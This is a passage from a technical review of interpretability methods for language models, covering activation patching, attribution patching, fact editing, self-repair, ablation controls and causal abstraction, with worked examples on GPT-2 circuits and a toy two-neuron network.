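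| Type of head | Position where it acts | What it attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Previous token | "went" | First "John" | Copies information about "John" to the next word |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Produces the same signal as the duplicate token heads by another route |
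| S-inhibition | Last word | Second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last word | "Mary" | Raises the score of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | Last word | "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Mostly names | Takes over if the name movers are removed |

Patching also gave evidence about what information some heads pass on. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with those from sentences where the repeated name had a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. With a different name in the same position, the reduction was less than 8% as large. These heads mainly transmit the repeated name's position, and the name movers then copy the name at the other position.

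The circuit explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. When Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with an average and left the MLPs intact, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The two responded alike when the researchers removed random sets or whole types of head, but a search for the worst case found sets where the results differed by up to 3.09, almost the entire original logit difference. The circuit must therefore leave out parts that the model can use. The researchers also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating Mary as well should confuse it. After they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention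 of John had no such effect.

Zhang and Nanda used this circuit to test patching. When they corrupted the second "John" and patched whole heads one at a time, they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. Noise also disrupted the circuit. The name movers normally put 58% of their attention on "Mary", but with noise on the second "John" they put 26% on one of the two names and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then repaired only about half of the logit difference, whereas it repaired all of it after a name swap.

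A head's measured effect could also change when another head changes, and patching one site at a time generally can't detect this. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) tested one link in this circuit and found that changing an S-inhibition head altered a name mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its usual size.

### Attribution patching

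Exact patching needs a separate run for every site, which is slow for a model with many thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score M changes as each number in an activation changes. If a is the activation in the base run and a′ the one in the source run, then

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

The researcher runs the network on both inputs to get a and a′, then uses a single backward pass to get the gradient at every site. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly between a and a′, as O does in the two-neuron network.

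The estimate can be far off in larger networks. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between estimated and exact effects for connections between components, and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in π0.5, a robot-control model.

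Some of this error can be corrected. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that most of it comes from the curvature of the score, which one extra gradient-like calculation can estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components account for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so patching those four exactly would remove most of it. Heimersheim and Nanda treat attribution patching as a way to speed up the search in large models.

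### Editing facts in other layers

Meng and colleagues tested their idea about stored facts by changing a model's weights. They treated the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value vector when given a key vector. The key k is the average activation of the MLP's neurons at the subject's last token. They searched for a value v that makes the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle, and replaced W with

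W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records how the MLP's neurons usually vary together, which lets the edit disturb other memories as little as possible. This method, called ROME, works well. Causal tracing had guided the choice of layer, so ROME's success looked like support for the causal tracing map.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. They measured the tracing effect for each fact at several layers, then edited the fact at each of those layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The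 choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME's scores left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) also found that ROME performs only slightly worse without its localization step.

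Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that editing one can override the others' contributions. They still think tracing is informative, since it revealed the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a storage site, is also weak. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) presents a case where the evidence from editing looks about as strong as it could be, although the behaviour isn't localized at the edited site. This weakens Dai and colleagues' case for knowledge neurons, which rests partly on editing those neurons.

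Activation patching therefore locates where a signal passes while the model is running. Restoring the residual-stream vector at layer 15 can bring back "Seattle" no matter which earlier layer's weights supplied the information. Even when an MLP's output has a large effect, the fact may be stored elsewhere, because the MLP may be amplifying something it received.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

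In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for storage more directly by copying parameters between two models with the same architecture. They used base Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and versions of them trained to follow instructions. Keeping the input fixed, they replaced the weights of one head or neuron in the base model with those from the trained version. They then measured how far this moved an internal activation towards a direction associated with following the instruction, as a share of the gap between the two models. For comparison, they copied activations from the trained model to the base model on the same input.

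When a model was instructed to write in capital letters, copying activations identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The neurons did much better on both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons may be sources of the signal and that the heads gather and route it.

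They also traced back from the top 20 heads to the neurons that supply them. Weight patching had directly found 34% to 37% of these neurons on average, depending on the model. The two methods are not fully independent, because the tracing also favours neurons whose weights changed in ways that matter to the signal.

Testing every neuron exactly in the 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days of computing time. A gradient approximation took 28 seconds, but its top 1,000 neurons included only about half of the top 1,000 from the exact test.

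Weight patching can find only differences between the two models, so it misses any part of an ability that the base model already had. Because it normally swaps one component at a time, it can also miss changes that work only in combination, just as denoising misses two neurons when the answer needs both.

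## Why a component's measured effect can mislead

Researchers use patching and ablation to measure each component's effect, then use these measurements to rank components and decide which ones belong to a circuit. Both uses treat the effect as a property of the component alone, although it also depends on what the rest of the network is doing, which can change in response to the intervention.

### Interaction effects

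Denoising and noising can disagree about the same component, as they did for both neurons in the two-neuron network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive exactly what separates them. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted one, and M the component. Y(a) is the output on the clean input, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean input with the component's value copied from the corrupted run. Then:

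Denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect, and it is the quantity Pearl called the natural indirect effect. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that uses Pearl's term for the noising effect.) Subtracting it from the noising effect leaves the interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

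Denoising measures only the pure indirect effect, while noising measures the pure indirect effect plus an interaction term (INT). INT is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network processes the clean input instead of the corrupted one.

In the two-neuron network, let a be 11 and a′ be 01, let H1 be the component, and score the answer 1 for True and 0 for False:

| Run | H1 | H2 | O | Score |
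|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Y(a′) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | 0 |
| Y(a′, M(a)), denoising | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Y(a, M(a′)), noising | −0.34 | 1.28 | −0.86 | 0 |

Denoising gives H1 an effect of 0 − 0 = 0. Noising gives it an effect of 1 − 0 = 1, and INT = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If we score O itself, both methods give 0.94 and INT is zero. The interaction therefore comes entirely from the threshold that turns O into an answer.

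A transformer has many such nonlinear steps. The residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of what the component wrote and what went around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (maximum curvature)

δM is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δB is the change in everything that bypasses the component. The curvature is that of the model's output as a function of the residual stream, and it is zero where the model's output responds linearly.

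### How far the two rankings of heads agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both methods on several tasks and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement and 0.603 for gender bias. For the indirect-object task ("John gave a drink to"), with three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

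Pairs of similar inputs agree best because they make both δM and δB small. For example, the two sentences in a grammatical agreement pair differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The same reasoning explains why Vig and colleagues found that the effects of attention heads were nearly additive on sentences where they changed a single pronoun.

Close pairs can also hide components that matter, though. When the researchers only swapped the two names in the indirect-object sentences, the correlation rose to 0.919, but all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26. Both sentences then contain a repeated name, so heads that help detect the repetition behave much the same in each. With unrelated names, noising ranks one of these heads second out of 144.

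The unrelated names give the following results for some heads in the circuit, in units of logit difference ("9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero):

| Head | Type | Denoising effect | INT | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 4 | 20 |
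| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 133 | 1 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 | 144 | 144 |

Name mover 9.6 looks harmful under noising but ranks second under denoising. Denoising misses S-inhibition head 8.6, which ranks first under noising, because that head only matters when the heads it works with are also processing the clean sentence. The top 26 heads by either score leave out some heads in the published circuit. The scores are also averages over 1,000 pairs of sentences, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the denoising effect varies between pairs by more than its average size.

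The effects of groups are no easier to predict. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from the corrupted sentence lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when the circuit's outputs have been replaced. Whether those 118 heads help with the task therefore depends on the state of the circuit.

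Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers built by compiling a known program into weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these models and found that the interactions were zero throughout in 99 of them. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the interactions in a trained model.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The negative interactions of the name movers are related to the older puzzle of why removing GPT-2 small's three name movers barely hurts the model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing them reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. When they also removed the eight backup name movers, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

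McGrath and colleagues measured this kind of repair in their 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. They compared a layer's direct effect, what its output adds to the answer's logit without passing through later layers, with the fall in that logit when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones. This was partly because a later attention layer contributed more, and partly because late MLPs, which normally push down the model's top answer, pushed it down less. For the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The repair occurred even though the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout.

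Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

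Part of it needs no reaction from any other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. A head that supports the prediction usually points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and reduces the factor to S′. Everything that remains then counts for slightly more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

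Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, not −0.5. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Setting a head's output to zero changes the scale more than replacing it with the head's output on another text, so the amount of self-repair depends partly on the type of ablation.

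Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation, and that these neurons differed from prompt to prompt. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

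Self-repair is probably not a serious problem for circuit-finding, because heads differ so much in importance that an important one usually still stands out when other components partly compensate for its removal. The risk of missing a head is greater when its importance is borderline and on narrow tasks, where the compensation can be complete.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is a single explanation. In their account, some later parts of the network already counteract a component's signal in normal operation, by an amount that depends on the signal's strength. When a researcher removes the component, this counteracting effect disappears with the signal, and nothing new switches on.

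To test this, they needed to weaken a signal gradually, whereas deletion tests only one strength. They used the one or two neurons per model that they had also swapped between matching true and false statements. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's values on a statement and on its partner, and let Δ be its value on the partner minus its value on the statement itself. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives it a dose of

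λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the partner's value.

Deleting a neuron doesn't correspond to a fixed dose. Suppose a neuron is at 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so that m = 4 and Δ = −2. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = 2 × 4/(−2) = −4, which puts it four times as far from the midpoint as its value on the false statement. On the false statement, Δ is +2 and the same deletion gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Setting the neuron to an average value of 4.5 instead gives +0.5 on the true statement and −0.5 on the false one. Two studies that ablate the same neuron in different ways may therefore be testing very different doses.

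The researchers then measured how much 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the correct answer at each dose. They had chosen directions that promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsity. Their law is a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at dose 0, and γ is a fixed slope. A direction with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the unaltered model, so it works against the correct answer. It contributes 1 at dose 0 and 3 at dose −1. A researcher who saw only the −1 and the 3 might think that a backup had switched on.

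Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope (Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights) and 16 had a positive one. The response also appears to be linear, because lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the linear relationship holds only within the signal's normal range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, perhaps because swapping in a partner's value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

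Other work also finds opposition in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, and cancels more when the previous layer's output is stronger. The paper found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this cancellation can't explain the backup heads there. Ahmad and colleagues did test their law on GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed it, all with negative slopes.

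A head can have a negative slope without having opposed the right answer beforehand. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, removing the name movers changed the effect of backup head 11.2 from −0.36 to +0.24, which is consistent with the head opposing the right answer until they were removed. Backup head 10.2 went from +0.05 to +0.31, so it was already helping slightly before the removal. Three other backup heads had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so the term "backup head" covers several kinds of behaviour.

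Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured what contributed to the repair. They removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the network made up for 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Heads known to suppress the model's leading answer accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and the net change in all other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51. Most of the remainder was rescaling. The 0.51 may include opposition from MLP neurons of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe, so the result doesn't refute their account, but it does show that weaker suppression by the known heads isn't enough to explain the repair.

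The amount of compensation also changes with model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads worth 0.5 of the logit difference from Pythia models, the 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it and slightly more, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up for only about a quarter. Preventing backup heads from responding in the larger model made the damage worse, so they were still compensating for some of it. Ablation may therefore be less misleading in larger models on this task, but McGrath and colleagues found 70% compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that this doesn't hold for every task.

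### Finding parts that matter only after a removal

Some backup components have no measurable effect on the output of the intact model. Suppose an output is the larger of two numbers, A = 2 and B = 1. Removing B or changing it slightly doesn't affect the output, so B looks like a component with no connection to it. But if we remove A first, the output is 1 and depends entirely on B. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model.

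To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure every head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. On GPT-2 small, this ranks a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score based on the intact model. The method requires two extra runs per head, far fewer than testing every combination, but the researcher must already know which main heads to remove. When they removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage to the model, the 94.1% figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance.

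Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a repeat search after removing the original circuit found almost nothing in any of four models. This search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### What patching one site at a time cannot detect

Researchers usually explain a circuit by combining effects they measured separately. If patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5, they assume that B would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head, A. Kadu and colleagues show why patching one head at a time generally can't test this assumption.

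Suppose A feeds B, B's output normally equals A's, and both are 1 in the clean run. Consider two possible formulas for the network's output:

Formula 1: Y = A + B

Formula 2: Y = A + B + (A − 1)(B − A)

| Experiment | A | B | Formula 1 | Formula 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 0 and let B recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

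The formulas give the same output whenever the researcher patches only one head, whatever the patched value. If the researcher patches A, B follows it, so B − A is zero. If the researcher patches B, A stays at 1, so A − 1 is zero. Only the last experiment, which controls both heads, distinguishes the formulas. They differ on what the explanation assumes. With A at 0, changing B from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1 under formula 1 but has no effect under formula 2.

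Kadu and colleagues calculated how much patching one site at a time can miss when each site depends linearly on the earlier ones and the output is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two sites, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching traces two lines through the clean state. A cubic along a line has four coefficients, but the two lines share the value at the clean state, so the data determine only 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 quantities. This leaves 3 out of 10, or 30%, undetermined. With five sites, the data determine 16 out of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

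Real connections aren't exactly linear, so patching single sites can reveal traces of an interaction that an exactly linear connection would hide. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patching always showed some sign of such an interaction, but the evidence was weak. In 171 of those runs, the interaction's mean-square signal was more than ten times as large when the researchers patched both sites together.

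They ran the missing experiments for the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. They changed an S-inhibition head, forced a name mover's output to different values, and checked whether the name mover's effect was the same as before. The median change was only 2.62%. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4% of the effect's usual size. A repeat on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, also found small changes.

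This supports adding the two heads' effects together, but it doesn't mean that the heads are independent. S-inhibition heads change what the name movers attend to and therefore what they write, and forcing the name mover's output leaves this influence out of the measurement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues included it when they studied negative name movers, and found a large interaction. Removing one S-inhibition head halved the effect of head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. Kadu and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the 2.62% is unusual, because most of the changes for comparison heads with no known role in the task were too close to rounding error.

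### Controls for head ablations

Even a straightforward ablation can mislead because of a coding error. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, began with one such error in existing code. An attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side in one vector, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. Removing a head requires setting its section of the vector to zero before the multiplication. The code zeroed the section afterwards, which removes part of every head's output. The resulting scores for GPT-2 small's 144 heads had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

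Scoring only whether the answers are right can also hide an effect, as in the two-neuron network. In Huang's main task, the model had to continue a repeated list of four words, and it did so correctly 99.5% of the time. In a second task, simple addition, it got every question wrong. Accuracy on addition therefore couldn't fall, and accuracy on the list task wouldn't show a loss of confidence that left the answers unchanged, so Huang scored the log probability of the right answer.

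The top five of 144 heads will look important in any sample, partly by chance. Huang therefore chose them on half of the copying examples and measured them on the other half, where removing one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, cutting the probability by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, which averaged 0.051. None of these sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five. The layer-matched comparison matters because four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where damage can affect everything that follows.

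These controls show that the heads matter for copying, but not that their effect is specific to copying. Removing them also lowered the log probability of correct answers to addition problems, by about two-thirds as much. For 7.8% of random sets of heads, the difference between the two tasks was at least as large. In a larger repeat that Huang had committed to in advance, that share rose to 27.4%. The smaller model DistilGPT2 did pass the test. For GPT-2, Huang claims only that the five heads affect copying more than comparable heads do, not that copying is their function.

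## Testing whether a network carries out a stated algorithm

Patching and ablation measure how much a part of a network affects the output, but they don't establish what the part computes. Causal abstraction tests a claim about the computation. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. They then change a variable in the algorithm and the matching part of the network in the same way, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

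### Predicting the answer in advance

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. One algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The network might work the same way, or it might add the numbers in another order or all at once. We can't determine which of these it does from its correct answers.

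Suppose a researcher thinks a site in the network holds S. They run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, but replace the activation at the site with its value from the source input (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the same swap sets S to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves z at 3, so the answer is 12. If the researcher is right, the network should also answer 12. If the site held only x, the network would answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the site had no effect on the sum, the answer would stay at 6.

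Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. The swap itself is ordinary activation patching, but the researcher first uses the algorithm to predict the result for every pair of base and source inputs. In a patching experiment, an answer of 9 would show that the site has an effect, whereas here it would be evidence against the researcher's claim.

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

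The researcher must state which part of the network corresponds to each variable and how to translate that part's activations into values of the variable. This correspondence is the alignment map, written τ (it has nothing to do with AI alignment). Let N(x, i) be the full state of the network when it runs on input x under intervention i, and let A be the same for the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention that τ can translate,

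τ(N(x, i)) = A(τ(x), τ(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, then run the algorithm. Both routes must give the same result, which mathematicians describe by saying that they commute. "Constructive" means that each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of neurons. These groups cannot overlap, but some neurons may belong to none of them.

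Most values that a researcher could give a neuron have no translation in the algorithm. In the two-neuron network, no input produces an H1 of 1.34, so nothing determines whether 1.34 stands for true or false. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, avoid this problem by using values from runs on real inputs. If H1's value comes from a run on input 10, it translates to the value the matching variable has when the algorithm runs on 10. This is why researchers test the condition with interchange interventions.

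Real networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same final answer. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

### Sixteen swaps in the two-neuron network

The two-neuron network outputs True when both its inputs are true. A simple algorithm for this stores the first input as V1 and the second as V2, and outputs True if both are true. We assign V1 to neuron H1 and V2 to neuron H2.

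This map looks reasonable. H1 is 0.94 or 0.60 when the first input is true and 0 or −0.34 when it is false, so a probe with a threshold of 0.3 would identify the first input from H1 without error.

To test V1, we take H1 from the source run and H2 from the base run, so O = H1(source) + H2(base) − 1.8. The table gives O for all 16 pairs:

| Base | Source 00 | Source 10 | Source 01 | Source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
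| 00 | −1.80 | −0.86 | −2.14 | −1.20 |
| 10 | −1.46 | −0.52 | −1.80 | −0.86 |
| 01 | −0.86 | 0.08 | −1.20 | −0.26 |
| 11 | −0.52 | 0.42 | −0.86 | 0.08 |

In the algorithm, the swap combines the source's first input with the base's second input, so the answer should be True in the four cells where the base is 01 or 11 and the source is 10 or 11. The network gives True in all of these except base 01 with source 11, where O is −0.26.

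The swap fails because H1 is 0.34 lower when the second input is true. On input 11, H2 offsets this by gaining 0.34 from the first input. But in the swap, H2 comes from a run in which the first input was false, so the sum is 0.34 too low.

The network and the algorithm agree on 15 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 94%. Under the strict definition, the one counterexample shows that the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network with this map. The swap in that counterexample raises O from −1.20 to −0.26, which is 73% of the rise from changing the whole input to 11. In a patching study, this would count as strong evidence that H1 matters. H1 does matter, but it doesn't behave like a variable that holds only the first input.

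An IIA of 94% is also less impressive than it sounds. The algorithm's answer is False for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that always answered False would score 75%. A site where swaps had no effect would also score 75%, because the swap changes the algorithm's answer for only four pairs. A reported IIA therefore means little without baselines like these. A stricter score would count only the four pairs for which the answer should change. The tested network gets three of them right (75%), the network that always answers False gets two, and the site with no effect gets none.

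A low IIA doesn't rule out the algorithm either, because the map may be wrong. Geiger and colleagues show that this network matches the algorithm perfectly if V1 and V2 are mapped to directions that combine both neurons. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the early work. Researchers had to choose which maps to test, and they could miss real structure if they chose the wrong ones.

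### A network that compares sentences

In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues applied the test to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The sentences came from templates with many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm produced the correct answers by comparing matching parts of the two sentences, first the words, then the phrases, then the whole sentences.

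The researchers trained BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word in both directions, on 500,000 examples. On the hardest version of the test, BERT got 88.50% right and the BiLSTM got 46.32%. They wanted to know whether BERT did well because it had learned something like the algorithm.

Each of the algorithm's steps was tested separately. One step compares the objects of the two sentences. For example, if the first sentence is "some baker eats some fresh bread" and the second is "some baker eats some bread", the first object is narrower than the second, so the first sentence entails the second. Replacing "narrower" with "broader", the result of comparing "chair" with "wooden chair", changes the algorithm's answer to neutral. If BERT stores the result of this comparison at some site, copying that site's activation from the chair sentences into its run on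 the bread sentences should also change BERT's answer to neutral.

For each of the 14 steps, the researchers tried sites in 11 of BERT's 12 layers, at the relevant words and at two special tokens. At every site, they ran swaps for all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network classified correctly. Each combination of step and layer took more than an hour on average. Instead of IIA, they reported the size of the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the same result as the algorithm. The set also had to include at least one pair for which the swap should change the answer.

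For almost every step, they found a sizeable set in BERT and a much smaller one in the BiLSTM. The comparison of objects fitted best at the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object. Probes could read the same comparison at nearly every site, but the swaps worked at only a few, which considerably narrowed the search for where the network uses this information rather than just contains it.

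The evidence that BERT follows the algorithm is weaker. The researchers selected each set after seeing which swaps worked. A set also needs only one pair for which the swap should change the answer, so it could consist mostly of pairs for which the answer should stay the same. The same procedure found much less in the BiLSTM, which gives the claim about BERT some support.

The training data also pushed BERT towards these steps. It included matching phrases on their own, labelled with the relation between them, and without these examples BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.51%. The study is therefore evidence that a network can combine steps it was taught in roughly the way the algorithm does, but it provides less evidence about whether networks learn such algorithms without help.

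### Other methods as tests of very small algorithms

Geiger and colleagues (2023) argue that mediation analysis, ablation and circuit analysis are special cases of causal abstraction, and that each also tests an algorithm, though one with only three variables.

For mediation analysis, the three variables form a chain:

X → Z → Y

In the causal chain X → Z → Y, X is the input, Z is the chosen set of neurons, and Y is the output. The researcher ignores the rest of the network. Since no arrow goes directly from X to Y, the chain is an abstraction of the network only if the input's whole effect on the output passes through Z. The indirect effect through Z then equals the total effect.

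In the two-neuron network, the chain fails if Z is H1 alone, because part of the input's effect passes through H2 and we would also need an arrow directly from X to Y. The chain holds if Z is both neurons together, but that is a very weak claim because the input can't reach the output by any other route.

For ablation, Z is a switch:

X → Y ← Z

The variable Z is 0 when the network runs normally and 1 when the researcher has removed a part, in which case the algorithm specifies the damage that should follow, such as wrong captions for pictures of dogs. Circuit analysis works the same way, except that setting Z to 1 cuts every connection outside the circuit and the algorithm specifies the behaviour that should remain.

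Neither of these algorithms contains a variable for the concept. An ablation experiment that targets "dog" has a variable for whether the researcher has removed something, but none whose value is "dog" or "not a dog". Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies test whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

The special cases of causal abstraction listed in the paper's 2025 journal version also include probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and methods that use only inputs and outputs. These last methods correspond to the algorithm X → Y, which can describe the behaviour of any network, so being a special case of causal abstraction doesn't make a method's results any stronger. The framework is more useful for comparing the strength of different claims. A circuit that preserves a behaviour and an algorithm that correctly predicts the outcome of a million swaps are both abstractions,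 but the second result rules out far more alternatives.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an organisation that works on AI safety, describes a related test that checks all parts of a hypothesis at once. The researcher again writes down an algorithm and states which parts of the network correspond to its variables. They then replace as many activations as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

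- If a part is supposed to carry a variable, they replace its activation with one from a random input that gives the variable the same value.
- If a part is supposed to be irrelevant, they replace its activation with one from any random input.

Researchers start at the output and work back towards the input, applying the same replacement rule to whatever feeds into each part. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well after these replacements as it did before.

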